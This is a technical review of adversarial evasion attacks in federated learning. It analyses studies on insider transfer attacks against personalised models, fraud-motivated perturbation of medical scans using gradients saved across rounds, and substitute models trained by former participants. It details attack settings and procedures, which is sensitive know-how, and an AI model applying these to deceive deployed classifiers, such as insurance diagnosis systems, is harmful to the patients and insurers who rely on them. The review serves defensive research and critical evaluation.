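 

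Robust accuracy is also measured on the attacker's images, while clean accuracy is measured on the victim's. A victim that has rarely seen the attacker's classes will misclassify some of those images even without a perturbation, and these errors count as a lack of robustness. The experiment lacks a control for this, which would be the victim's accuracy on the attacker's unaltered images. If locally trained victims classified 33% of them correctly, the perturbations had no effect. For FedEM, the attack probably accounts for somewhat less than the full drop from 0.76 to 0.13. This measurement problem affects FedAvg least, because every client has the same model and each client's data serves as both the attacker's and the victim's.

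### Does accuracy cost robustness?

Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sharing information makes models more accurate but helps attacks transfer. The published CIFAR-10 figures fit this, since the three methods rank in opposite orders on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy against insiders.

How much the trade-off matters depends on how often attacks occur. If a share p of a client's inputs is adversarial, its overall accuracy is

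(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Based on the published figures, and ignoring the difference in test images, FedAvg has the highest overall accuracy until about 57% of inputs are adversarial. FedEM is best between 57% and 66%, and local training is best above 66%. A spam filter might face such a high proportion of adversarial inputs, but most classifiers would not.

The preprint's results for four datasets fit the description less well. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy against insiders.

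| Dataset | FedAvg | FedEM | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.31, 0.01 | 0.34, 0.03 | 0.29, 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.80, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.19 |
| MovieLens | 0.51, 0.00 | 0.64, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.12 |

FedEM beats FedAvg on both measures in every row, so a federation that chose FedEM would need more computation but lose nothing on either measure. Marfoq and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, with 80 clients, supports the preprint's ranking, with clean accuracy of 84.3% for FedEM and 78.2% for FedAvg. The published version is the exception, with 0.93 for FedAvg and 0.76 for FedEM. Differences in data splits and training settings could explain this, but a trade-off that disappears when these change is not a general property of personalised training.

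The remaining trade-off is between FedEM and local training, and its size depends heavily on the dataset. Of the four datasets, separate training gave strong protection only on CIFAR-10, where the robust accuracy of local models in the preprint is 73% of their clean accuracy. The figure is 33% on CelebA, where the task is to sort faces into 16 combinations of smiling, sex, glasses and hats. It is 20% on MovieLens, where the model sorts users into five groups by their film ratings, and 14% on CIFAR-100.

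Even there, the local models had low accuracy before any attack. They scored 38% in the published version and 52% in the preprint, compared with 70.2% for local models in Marfoq and colleagues' experiment. The experiments don't show whether more accurate local models would have resisted the attacks equally well.

A small test of another kind of personalisation gave similar results. Eight clients trained a five-layer network on handwritten characters, averaging some layers across clients and keeping the others private. Sharing more layers made the models less accurate and, overall, easier to attack. With two shared layers, accuracy was 0.82 and targeted attacks succeeded 82% of the time. With three, accuracy fell to 0.71 and attack success rose to 94%. With four, accuracy was 0.43 and attack success was 90%.

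### Distances between decision boundaries

To explain the differences in transfer, Kim and colleagues measure how far apart two clients' decision boundaries lie, using the method of Tramèr and colleagues. Starting from an image x that both models classify correctly, they move in a direction d until a model's label changes. If N(h, x) is the distance at which this happens for model h, the distance between the boundaries of A and V is

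I(A, V, x) = |N(A, x) − N(V, x)|.

The "legitimate" version of the measure moves towards the nearest image of another class, and the "adversarial" version moves towards an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the preprint reports adversarial distances of 49.7 between local models, 10.0 between FedEM models and zero under FedAvg. Robust accuracy follows the same order.

On CelebA, the adversarial distance was greater between FedEM clients (12.8) than between local clients (8.61), yet the FedEM clients had lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the two distances were almost equal.

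One reason may be the absolute value in the formula. If A's boundary is 2 units away and V's is 5, a perturbation of length 3 fools A but not V. Swapping the distances reverses the result but leaves the measure at 3. Outliers may also matter, because a few images with very distant boundaries can raise an average without making the others safer. The code for the experiments, *pFedDef v1*, also measures gradient alignment, which is more directly related to the first-order effect of a perturbation. Under FedAvg, the alignment is perfect by construction.

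### How large the perturbations were

The published attack takes ten steps of 0.01, each following the sign of the gradient, so no value can change by more than 0.1 in total, regardless of the L2 budget of 4.5. Kim and colleagues do not state how they scaled the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, the cap is about 25 brightness levels, three times the usual limit of 8. If they normalised the images by dividing by a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.25, which is typical for CIFAR-10, the cap is only 5 or 6 levels. That would be below the usual limit and would make the attacks' near-total success more impressive.

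The boundary distances suggest that the inputs were normalised. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images could be at most 55.4 apart, so a difference of 49.7 between two boundaries would be implausibly large. This isn't proof, because a search along a straight line can continue past the range of valid pixel values.

The preprint describes an attack with a budget of 4.0 and steps of 0.05, while *Grey-Box Defense for Personalized Federated Learning*, a conference poster by Kim, Madaan and colleagues, describes one with a budget of 4.5 and steps of 0.01. Yet the two report identical CelebA results, so at least one description is probably wrong.

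The step size also affects what extra steps can do. On a CIFAR-10 image, a step of 0.05 in every value has an L2 norm of 2.8, so the attack can reach its limit of 4.0 at the second step and use the other eight to refine the direction. With steps of 0.01, it takes nine steps to reach 4.5. Adding steps before that point makes the perturbation larger as well as better aimed, so comparing step counts would not isolate the effect of recomputing the gradient. The preprint varies the number of steps only for the examples used in adversarial training, where using more than five made little difference.

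### Local tuning and colluding clients

Local tuning is a simpler way to personalise a model. Each client continues to train the finished global model on its own data and keeps the result. In Marfoq and colleagues' experiments, tuning for one pass over the local data raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.2% to 82.3% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 40.9% to 39.0%.

In their preprint, Kim and colleagues tuned FedAvg models that had already undergone adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose steadily with more tuning as the clients' models moved apart. Clean accuracy first rose and then fell because of overfitting, so a little tuning improved both. An attacker could respond by computing perturbations on the last global model instead of its own tuned copy, since every victim's model was tuned from that global model.

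The preprint also tested attacks by up to three malicious FedEM clients working together, each computing a perturbation for the same image and then sending out the average. Attacks on undefended FedEM models succeeded more often with more attackers. Each attacker relied on a single component, so three attackers together covered all the components of the victims' models.

But one client could do the same alone, because FedEM gives every client all three components. If the components' gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the gradients of clients A and V from the earlier example is 0.38. It rises to 0.85 if A weights the components equally instead of using its own mixture. Under an L2 budget, each cosine is also the fraction of the greatest possible first-order damage to V that A's attack does. Real components are more alike, so the gain would be smaller.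 Still, the main experiment may understate the risk from a single client that uses everything the server sends it.

### Tests since 2023

In *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, Fan and Chen (2026) attacked several common personalised methods through malicious clients and found large drops in accuracy on multiple datasets. They conclude that personalised federated learning is more vulnerable to transfer attacks than centralised training. Kim and colleagues found that FedEM resists insiders better than FedAvg, which is compatible with this conclusion because the baselines differ. FedAvg gives insiders the same model as the victim, while centralised training need not give participants any model to attack with. Fan and Chen call their work the first systematic study of adversarial threats to personalised federated learning, although Kim and colleagues had measured such attacks more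 than three years earlier. Xiong and colleagues, also in 2026, studied transfer under FedProx, which produces a single global model.

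## Three medical clients: what more attack steps buy

Kim and colleagues gave all their attackers the same ten steps. In two papers from October 2023, Darzi, Dubost, Sijtsema and van Ooijen varied the number of steps and timed each attack. Both papers use the same data, network and three-client federation. In the first, they tested ordinary FGSM and PGD. In the second, they let the attacker save gradients during training so that it needs only one step afterwards.

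The attacker's assumed motive is fraud. If an insurer uses software to confirm a diagnosis before paying a claim, a client that helped train the software's model could alter a scan until the software finds a tumour. Computing time matters because the attacker may not have a graphics processor and because tissue slides can be very large.

### The federation and the attack

The three clients represent hospitals. They train a network of six convolutional and five fully connected layers with FedAvg for 50 rounds, making 20 passes over their own data in each round. Two of the three tasks are to detect a type of brain tumour in MRI scans of 100 × 100 pixels, meningioma in one (1,437 images) and glioma in the other (1,426 images). The third, which the papers call pathology, is to detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using 2,150 tissue images of 96 × 96 pixels. To make the data non-IID,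 Darzi and colleagues cut each dataset into chunks and gave each client images from only some of them. Differential-privacy noise leaves the hospitals with slightly different copies of the global model.

After training, one client perturbs 100 of its test images using its own copy of the model. Darzi and colleagues then count how many predicted labels change on each of the three clients' models, including the attacker's. Each client attacks in turn and the published figures are averages, so they come from about 300 images per task. Neither paper gives error bars. For a success rate near 30%, 300 independent images would give a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

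### Twice the time, less than twice the success

This table shows the results for PGD with 20 and 40 steps. The times are for one batch of images.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Success, 20 steps | Success, 40 steps | Time, 20 steps | Time, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.12% | 27.52% | 32.99% | 3.423 s | 6.794 s |
| Glioma | 61.84% | 51.83% | 63.77% | 3.420 s | 6.793 s |
| Pathology | 77.01% | 60.98% | 82.27% | 5.464 s | 10.843 s |

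Computation time grows linearly with the number of steps. Each step takes about 0.17 seconds on the MRI scans and 0.27 seconds on the pathology images, whether the attack has 20 steps or 40. Success grows more slowly, although Darzi and colleagues describe the relation between computation and attack power as linear too. Doubling the steps raised the success rate, in relative terms, by only 20% on meningioma, 23% on glioma and 35% on pathology. On meningioma, the first 20 steps added about 8 percentage points of success per second, and the next 20 added 1.6. On pathology, the figures were 11 and 4.

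The pathology result also shows that attack success is an imperfect measure of damage. The task has only two labels, and the models classified 77.01% of clean images correctly. If the attacked images were typical, at most 77.01% of the predictions could change from right to wrong. Since 82.27% changed, at least 5 points of the attack's success must have come from turning wrong answers into right ones. That would matter to an attacker who wants to cause errors, but perhaps not to a fraudster who wants a particular diagnosis.

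### How large a perturbation, and how large a step

The papers vary two settings besides the number of steps. One is the perturbation budget ε. Attacks on all clients were noticeably weaker at 0.01. Success rose with ε up to a point, after which larger budgets brought no corresponding gain. Darzi and colleagues put the best range at 0.03 to 0.05. In the first paper, they had inspected FGSM images by eye at budgets from 0.01 to 0.10 and found limited distortion below 0.05. A budget of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 6 if they run from −1 to 1.

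A later measurement suggests that perturbations at the top of this range are easier to see than they seemed. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and perturbed medical images using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, and treated anything below 0.85 as perceptible. At ε = 0.05, the index was between 0.64 and 0.75 on all three datasets. At ε = 0.03, the perturbation was imperceptible by this standard on CT images of organs and on images of colon tissue, but perceptible on images of kidney cells. The images and preprocessing differ from those in the Darzi papers, so the thresholds may not carry over exactly.

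The other setting is the step size α. With ε fixed at 0.03, Darzi and colleagues found that steps of 0.007 transferred best on MRI scans and that larger steps transferred much worse. On pathology, steps of about 0.007 worked best against the attacker's own model, though smaller steps also did well. In the second paper, the best value was 0.005. Step size mattered most for glioma and made a negligible difference on the other two tasks.

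A middle step size makes sense for PGD because the attack ends before using its budget if the steps are too small, and cannot make fine corrections if they are too large. For example, if the change to a pixel has reached the limit of +0.03 when its gradient changes sign, a step of 0.007 moves it back to 0.023, but a step of 0.05 moves it to −0.02, most of the way to the opposite limit.

An attacker can find good settings without access to anyone else's model. Darzi and colleagues report that success against the attacker's own copy was highly correlated with success against the other clients, so settings that improve the attack on that copy tend to improve it on the others. They suggest that developers run the same search to find a system's worst-case vulnerability.

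### Why FGSM's successes transfer more often

FGSM matched or beat 40-step PGD on the error transfer rate, which includes only examples that fooled the attacker's own model. FGSM's rate was 84.80% compared with PGD's 83.73% on meningioma, 82.32% compared with 74.89% on glioma, and 90.67% compared with 79.86% on pathology. The one-point difference on meningioma is too small to be meaningful with so few images. Darzi and colleagues found that PGD had higher raw success.

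PGD can have higher raw success than FGSM but a lower transfer rate because it also fools the attacker's model on harder images. Suppose FGSM fools that model on 50 images out of 100, and 45 of them also fool the target. Its transfer rate is 90%. PGD fools the attacker's model on the same 50 images, of which the same 45 transfer, and on 40 harder ones, of which 27 transfer. Its transfer rate is only 80% (72 out of 90), but it fools the target on 72 images instead of 45. The harder images need a perturbation that closely fits the attacker's copy of the model, which makes it more likely to fail on a slightly different copy.

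Perturbation size may also contribute to the result. PGD with small steps may not use the full ε, so some of its examples may cross the attacker's decision boundary but not reach the target's. Darzi and colleagues don't give the step size for the transfer test, so we can't tell whether the result comes from overfitting or from small perturbations.

The better attack therefore depends on the fraud. FGSM wastes fewer attempts, so it suits someone who can pick any scan from a hospital's archive, while PGD's higher raw success rate suits someone who needs a false result for one particular patient.

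### Gradients saved from earlier rounds

A client in a federation sees more than the final model, because it receives a new global model in every round it joins. Darzi and colleagues use this to prepare a perturbation in advance, which they call cross-round noise. During the last five or ten rounds, the attacker trains honestly, and it also does the following with the images it plans to alter:

1. It adds the noise δ stored from the previous round to each image x and runs both versions through the new global model.
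2. It computes the input gradient of L(g(x + δ; wₜ), g(x; wₜ)), where g is the model's output. This loss grows as the prediction on the noisy image moves away from the prediction on the clean one.
3. It subtracts each colour channel's mean from the gradient, which removes any tendency to brighten or darken the whole channel.
4. It projects the result so that no value exceeds ε in either direction, and stores it for the next round.

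After training, FGSM or PGD starts from the image plus the stored noise instead of from the unaltered image or a random point nearby.

This should improve transfer because the global models of successive rounds are similar but not identical, and each copy also carries fresh privacy noise. A direction that raises the loss on several of them is less likely to be specific to one, much as momentum smooths out brief changes of direction within a single attack. It is less clear how much the earlier rounds matter. The paper's text describes noise that the attacker updates repeatedly, but the printed algorithm replaces the stored noise with the new projected gradient each time. If the algorithm is read literally, earlier rounds affect the result only by determining where the attacker computes the next gradient.

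In the reported results, single-step PGD with noise from the last ten rounds changed 63.92% of labels on meningioma, 70.55% on glioma and 90.92% on pathology. It took 0.217, 0.216 and 0.354 seconds per batch, respectively, about 1/31 of the time needed for 40 steps from a random start. It was also nearly twice as successful as the 40-step attack on meningioma.

### A baseline that could not use its budget

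Darzi and colleagues ran this comparison with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.001. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel value at most 0.04 from its starting point, and a random start is often on the wrong side of the original value. The comparison therefore does not show that one prepared step beats 40 steps of a well-chosen size.

The average shortfall is easy to calculate if the sign of each gradient stays the same throughout. Call the direction that raises the loss positive. PGD starts at a random offset u, spread evenly between −ε and +ε, and after k steps it has reached u + kα, or ε if that is smaller. As long as kα is no more than 2ε, the mean displacement in the useful direction is

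kα − (kα)²/(4ε).

The second term is the movement lost by values that have already reached the limit. For 20 steps the formula gives 0.020 − 0.002 = 0.018, and for 40 steps it gives 0.040 − 0.008 = 0.032. FGSM moves every value by 0.05 in one step. For a small perturbation, the rise in loss is proportional to this movement, so 20 steps would produce about 36% of FGSM's rise and 40 steps about 64%. If some gradient signs change between steps, PGD moves the values even less, though the direction may be better.

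The same arithmetic complicates the comparison between 20 and 40 steps. If the sign stays fixed, the extra 20 steps increase the mean useful displacement by 78%. Some of the added success must come from that larger perturbation, and we can't tell from the figures how much came from recomputing the gradient. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much extra steps would help an attacker who already uses the whole budget.

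A value needs 100 steps of 0.001 to cross from one limit to the other, but only 20 steps of 0.005, the size that worked best elsewhere in the same paper. A 20-step attack with the larger step size would have taken the same amount of computation as the one in the table and could have used its full perturbation budget.

PGD's low success on meningioma is another sign of a weak baseline. The 32.99% average for 40 steps includes attacks on the attacker's own model, which require no transfer. If PGD had fooled that model on every image, the average over three clients would be at least 33.3%, even if it never fooled the other two. Combining the average with the transfer rate of 83.73% suggests that PGD changed only about 37% of labels on the attacker's own model. This estimate is rough, but it is far below the success rate of more than 99% that plain iterative attacks achieved on undefended source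 networks in the ImageNet comparisons.

The prepared attack did not have this problem, because the stored noise can already use the full 0.05. If its single PGD step also had size 0.001, that step contributed at most a fiftieth of the 0.05 limit, and almost all the success came from the stored noise. Darzi and colleagues also describe their one-step attack as FGSM, which would take a step of size ε. The total change could then reach 0.10 unless they clipped it back to ε, and their description of FGSM with a reused start doesn't mention clipping.

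The timing table omits plain FGSM, which would have been the natural comparison because it takes one step, uses the whole budget and needs no preparation. Darzi and colleagues plot FGSM and PGD with and without the stored noise at various values of ε, and report that the noise improved transfer throughout. Reusing gradients therefore probably helps, but the factor of 31 comes from a comparison with a poorly tuned attack.

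### Work done before the clock starts

The timing covers only the last step. The attacker has already computed gradients in each of the last ten rounds, which Darzi and colleagues say it can do alongside local training "with similar epochs". At one gradient per round, preparation for an MRI batch would take about 1.7 seconds, and the whole attack would be about 3.5 times faster than 40-step PGD instead of 31 times. At one gradient for each of the 20 local passes in a round, preparation would take about 34 seconds, and the whole attack would be five times slower than 40-step PGD.

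The attacker must also have the test images during training, because it updates the noise for those same images in every round. A fraudster with an archive of scans could do this, but not one who has to alter a scan taken after training ended. An attacker who has the images early could instead run an ordinary long PGD attack on them as soon as the final model arrives, and keep the results until it needs them. The stored noise is most useful when the attacker has the images in advance but must run the final attack quickly on a weak device.

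Its effect on the error transfer rate depends on the attack. This table gives the change, in percentage points, from the rates without stored noise:

| Task | FGSM, 5 rounds | FGSM, 10 rounds | PGD, 5 rounds | PGD, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | +1.5 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Glioma | +4.7 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +7.4 |
| Pathology | −5.9 | −4.7 | +6.9 | +7.1 |

Cross-round noise raised the rate for PGD in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.2 points. For FGSM the average gain was only 0.4 points, and on pathology the rate fell by about 5 or 6 points. Darzi and colleagues conclude simply that the noise increases transferability, but this difference between the attacks would be expected if the noise helped PGD mainly by giving it the reach that its small steps lacked, since FGSM already had that reach. The gains for FGSM on glioma suggest that combining several models may also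 have a real benefit. Ten rounds of noise were no better overall than five.

### Privacy noise as partial protection

Without privacy noise, every example that fooled the attacker's copy of the final model would also fool the other hospitals' copies. If the hospitals used the copies that the server last sent them, the transfer rates of ordinary FGSM and PGD measure how much protection the noise gave. By that measure, the noise stopped between 9% and 25% of the examples that had worked on the attacker's copy. Darzi and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often against the other clients than against the attacker, and call differential privacy an option but "not very reliable". More noise would make the copies differ more but also make them less accurate. Neither paper gives the accuracy of the same models without noise, so the accuracy lost for even this much protection is unknown.

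Noise seemed to limit transfer more in models that had also trained on adversarial examples. *Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) used the same kind of three-client federation, but its server retrained the global model on adversarial images before sending each client a copy with its own noise. In these defended models, the attacker succeeded two to four times as often against its own copy as on average across clients. In undefended models, it succeeded about equally often against every client's copy.

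Darzi and colleagues also compared defended models with and without differential privacy at four values of ε from 0.01 to 0.07. Adding differential privacy lowered average attack success modestly on pathology images, from 12.19% to 9.58%, and much more on MRI scans, from 6.41% to 0.32%. The MRI result is suspicious because success stayed at 0.31% or 0.32% even though the largest ε was seven times the smallest. A model that gave nearly every image the same label would also produce this pattern, and the comparison doesn't report accuracy on clean images, which could rule this out. They say their system keeps accuracy comparable to conventional training, but that the trade-off between privacy noise and accuracy needs more study.

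### Medical federations in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* reported few works that try to strengthen evasion attacks in federated learning. Recent medical studies mostly use FGSM and PGD to test a model or a defence. For example, *Federated CLIP for Resource-Efficient Heterogeneous Medical Image Classification* (2025) applies both attacks to skin images with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Under FGSM, average accuracy was 33.85% for the proposed method and about 10% for lightweight fine-tuning methods.

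Fime and colleagues came closest to repeating the comparison of one attack step with many. Their five clients trained classifiers on top of CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text, and kept CLIP's image encoder fixed. The attacker had full access to one client's model. Their PGD took ten steps and, like the baseline in the second Darzi paper, could not use its whole budget. The table applies the earlier formula to their settings and adds the success rates under FedAvg on CT images of organs.

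| Setting | ε | α | Mean useful displacement, PGD | Success, FGSM | Success, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0051 | 24.31% | 13.64% |
| Medium | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0092 | 34.69% | 26.39% |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.0255 | 37.45% | 42.07% |

FGSM beat ten-step PGD at the weak and medium settings. At the medium setting, PGD covered less than a third of FGSM's distance. Fime and colleagues also trained versions in which the clients updated all of CLIP. In those versions, FGSM was ahead at the medium setting under all four federated methods they tried, while PGD was ahead at the strong setting under three.

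PGD still beat FGSM in some cases, despite its shorter reach. With the image encoder fixed, PGD at the medium setting succeeded 94.72% of the time under FedProx, compared with 60.77% for FGSM. Under FedBN, which keeps each client's normalisation layers private, the figures were 96.88% and 72.74%. These models were apparently so fragile that a small, well-aimed change was enough to fool them.

In *MedFedPure*, Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025) tested PGD on a ten-client federation that detected tumours in brain MRI scans. They used seven steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.015, so an attack starting from the unaltered image could reach the limit in five steps. For a random start, the formula gives a mean useful displacement of about 91% of the budget. Accuracy fell from 98.33% to 49.50%, no better than guessing between tumour and no tumour, even though the model had trained on adversarial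 examples. The budget was less than a third of the one in Darzi and colleagues' timing test, where 40 steps changed a third of the labels on meningioma scans. The networks, images and training all differed, so step size can't explain the whole difference in results.

Karami and colleagues raised accuracy under attack to 87.33% with a defence that flags suspicious scans and cleans them with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise. On the brain scans, the defence flags the 18% of images that a second network reconstructs worst. If they applied that cut-off to the perturbed test images alone, cleaning could have added at most 18 points of the 38-point gain, and the rest would have to come from other differences between the two systems. They leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

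## Former participants who train a substitute model

Each hospital in the Darzi experiments could read its own copy of the model. Li, Gao and Wang ask how much damage clients can do when they can't read the model and have only their training data.

The attackers join a federation and train honestly. After training ends, they pool their data and train a classifier as a substitute for the global model. They use PGD on the substitute to perturb images, which they then submit to the global model. The server has no suspicious updates to reject, and expelling the attackers afterwards doesn't help, since they keep their data.

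In the main experiments, Li and colleagues divide CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random among 100 clients, so each holds 500. The clients train either a ResNet50 (a 50-layer image classifier) or the small convolutional network (CNN) that McMahan and colleagues used. Further experiments use other datasets, including ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic collection of photographs. PGD takes ten steps from the unaltered image, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200. Because accuracy affects transfer, Li and colleagues stop training when a ResNet50 reaches 90% accuracy on clean images, or when a CNN reaches 75%.

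### All the data, but not the weights

In the first case, the attackers hold all the training data. Li and colleagues trained some ResNet50 models on CIFAR-10 in a federation and others centrally, and used each kind as both source and target of the adversarial examples. The table gives the transfer rates.

| Source model | Federated target | Centralised target |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 99.83% | 97.67% |
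| Centralised | 71.94% | 91.48% |

The federated source and target were presumably separate models, because an identical copy would give exactly 100%. Even so, the attack worked almost as well as one that uses the target's own weights. An attacker who trained centrally on the same data lost 28 points against the federated target.

Federated training produced the better source model for both federated and centralised targets. Against a centralised target, the federated source in the table beat the centralised one. The CNNs gave the same result, with transfer rates of 71.84% for the federated source and 68.19% for the centralised one. Averaging may smooth out peaks in the loss that depend on one training sample, which would fit Demontis and colleagues' account of good source models, but the experiments don't test this. Li and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer better between models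 trained in the same way. This is true if the source is fixed, since each source in the table did best against a target trained the same way, but it doesn't hold when comparing sources against a centralised target.

Federated clients use plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, while centralised models and substitutes use a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. These settings, rather than the location of the data, may explain some of the gap between federated and centralised models.

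### How much data the attackers need

Real attackers would hold only part of the data. The next table shows transfer rates against the federated ResNet50 as the number of colluding clients grows. A plain substitute is trained centrally from scratch and attacked with ordinary PGD.

| Colluding clients out of 100 | Plain substitute | With augmentation and pretraining | With AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
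| 1 | about 3% | 36% | |
| 2 | about 3% | 48% | |
| 3 | | | over 80% |
| 5 | | 70% | |
| 7 | | 80% | |
| 10 | 58% | over 80% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | | |
| 30 | 84% | | |
| 100 | 72% | | |

With a plain substitute, adversarial examples from one or two clients rarely transfer, because a network trained on 500 or 1,000 images is inaccurate and its decision boundary lies far from the global model's. Li and colleagues improve the substitute by pretraining it on ImageNet and using AutoAugment, which automatically chooses image transformations, to make the training images more varied. Together, these methods raise one client's transfer rate from about 3% to 36%, but pretraining draws on more than a million outside photographs, and the reported figures don't separate its contribution from that of augmentation.

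Stronger attacks also raise the transfer rate. AutoAttack runs several attacks that need no tuning and keeps the adversarial examples that fool the source model. Three clients were enough for it to reach a transfer rate above 80%. The skip attack, which gives more weight to gradients that pass through a ResNet's shortcut connections, needed ten clients to do the same.

The plain substitute's transfer rate peaks at about 90% with 20 clients and then falls, so attackers with all the data do worse than attackers with a fifth of it. Li and colleagues suggest that more data at first makes the substitute more accurate and brings its boundary closer to the target's. In their account, once the two models are about equally accurate, the remaining difference is that the substitute was trained centrally and the target in a federation, which more data can't change.

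To test this, they trained the substitute with FedAvg, dividing the attackers' pooled images among simulated clients on the attackers' own machine. The transfer rate then kept rising with the amount of data and reached 99%, which supports the explanation. Training length could also contribute to the fall. A full-data substitute stops training as soon as it reaches 90% accuracy, but one with a fifth of the data may never reach that level and so may train for longer.

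The attackers don't need to know how the real federation divided the data. Li and colleagues compared substitutes trained on the original division with substitutes trained on a new random one, and found no significant difference (p = 0.393). With only four repeats, they could have missed a small effect.

Attackers seem to benefit when the global model has trained on their own images. Adversarial examples made with substitutes trained on other images from the same distribution transferred less well, and those made with substitutes trained on CIFAR-100 were ineffective against a CIFAR-10 model. This advantage is the best argument for treating former participants as a separate threat from outsiders who collect similar data.

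An outsider could instead query the global model and train a substitute on its outputs. In Li and colleagues' comparison, that approach did slightly better than the plain substitute but worse than the federated one at every amount of data. It needs one query per image, so labeling as many images as a single client holds takes 500 queries. An operator may charge for those queries or notice them.

Fewer attackers can achieve a high transfer rate in a smaller federation. With ten clients, one attacker achieved a transfer rate above 60% and two achieved 90%. With 30 clients, three attackers achieved more than 70% and five achieved 90%. These results are close to those for similar shares of a 100-client federation, where 10% of the clients achieved 58% and 20% achieved 90%. However, the training set has 50,000 images in every case, so a tenth of the clients always holds 5,000. The experiments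 therefore can't separate the effect of the attackers' share from that of the number of images they hold.

### Where the abstract's 3% comes from

In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Li and colleagues report an attack rate of over 80% "using only 3% of the client's data". The body of the paper shows that this means all the images of three clients out of 100, which is 1,500 images. The abstract's wording could also be read as 3% of one client's images, which would be 15 images.

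The figure also depends on AutoAttack, apparently combined with augmentation and pretraining. With ordinary PGD and a plain substitute, the rate for two clients was only about 3%. The "attack rate" is a transfer rate, calculated only over adversarial images that fooled the substitute. The paper reports higher rates, 85% for AutoAttack with ten clients and 99% for a federated substitute with all the data, although the abstract implies that this figure is the highest.

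The introduction gives different transfer rates, 70% with five clients and 80% with seven when augmentation is used, and says AutoAttack raises these to 81% and 85%. All the figures are compatible if AutoAttack's transfer rate rises only slightly with the number of clients, from just over 80% with three to 81% with five and 85% with seven or ten. The 3% claim would then be correct for the strongest version of the attack.

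### More clients, uneven data and wider averaging

Li and colleagues next kept the attack the same and varied the number of clients that share the 50,000 images, how unevenly the images are divided, and how many clients the server averages in each round. The table gives each factor's Spearman correlation with the transfer rate. +1 means the rate always rises as the factor rises, and −1 means it always falls as the factor rises.

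| Factor increased | ResNet50 | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Maximum classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Maximum classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Evenness of each client's label mix (Dirichlet α) | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Inequality in dataset size | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Clients averaged per round, full-data source | −0.79 | −0.83 |
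| Clients averaged per round, 30-client source | −0.71 | −0.77 |

Transfer became harder as the data spread over more clients and as the server averaged updates from more of them. For the ResNet50, every kind of unevenness in the clients' data also reduced transfer. For the CNN, limiting the number of classes per client reduced transfer, but unevenness in label mix (p = 0.76) and dataset size (p = 0.84) had no detectable effect. The evidence that uneven data hinders transfer is therefore much stronger for the ResNet50, the larger network.

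The significance threshold is lenient, at 0.1 for each of 14 tests. Dividing it by 14 to correct for multiple tests leaves ten correlations significant, including all those for the number of clients and for averaging. The paper gives two sets of p-values for the number of clients, 0.03 and 0.01 in the text but 0.003 and below 0.001 in the appendix, though either set would pass the original 0.1 threshold. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. The correlation is −1 whether a rate falls steadily from 72% to 70% or from 72% to 20%.

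A more serious limitation is that Li and colleagues trained the source model centrally in these experiments. More clients and more uneven data make the federated target less like a centralised model, so perturbations from a centralised source work less well. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid much of this difference by training the substitute in a federated manner, but they didn't measure whether the correlations would still hold in that case.

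They do recommend that defenders average more clients per round, and report the same falling trend when updates are combined with Krum, the geometric mean or the trimmed mean instead. The Krum result is hard to explain by averaging, because Krum in its basic form keeps only the client update closest to the others. Selecting more clients gives it more candidates but no larger average. Something else about selecting more clients may cause part of the trend.

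### Are federated models more robust?

Li and colleagues argue that a federated model is more robust than a centralised one when both are equally accurate on clean images. The table reports a test of this claim on CIFAR-10, with PGD computed on each target's own weights. "Full" training means 200 passes over the data for centralised models, 400 rounds for the federated ResNet50, and 600 rounds for the federated CNN.

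| Model and length of training | Federated: clean | Federated: robust | Centralised: clean | Centralised: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, equal accuracy | 90.29% | 0.05% | 90.20% | 0.01% |
| ResNet50, full | 92.31% | 0.02% | 95.24% | 0.40% |
| CNN, equal accuracy | 75.09% | 3.68% | 75.06% | 1.24% |
| CNN, full | 76.83% | 3.98% | 82.41% | 0.35% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training, equal accuracy | 80.05% | 36.44% | 81.23% | 23.27% |
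| ResNet50 with adversarial training, full | 81.05% | 39.11% | 89.46% | 46.09% |

For the undefended ResNet50, the advantage at equal accuracy is 0.05% versus 0.01%, or five correct answers versus one on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Both models fail almost completely, and the order reverses with full training.

The ImageNet200 results support the claim better. The federated model's robust accuracy was 13.42%, compared with 3.68% for the centralised model. The budget of 2/255 is a quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget, so the attack leaves enough images correctly classified for a difference to show. Even so, the federated model misclassified more than 86% of the perturbed images.

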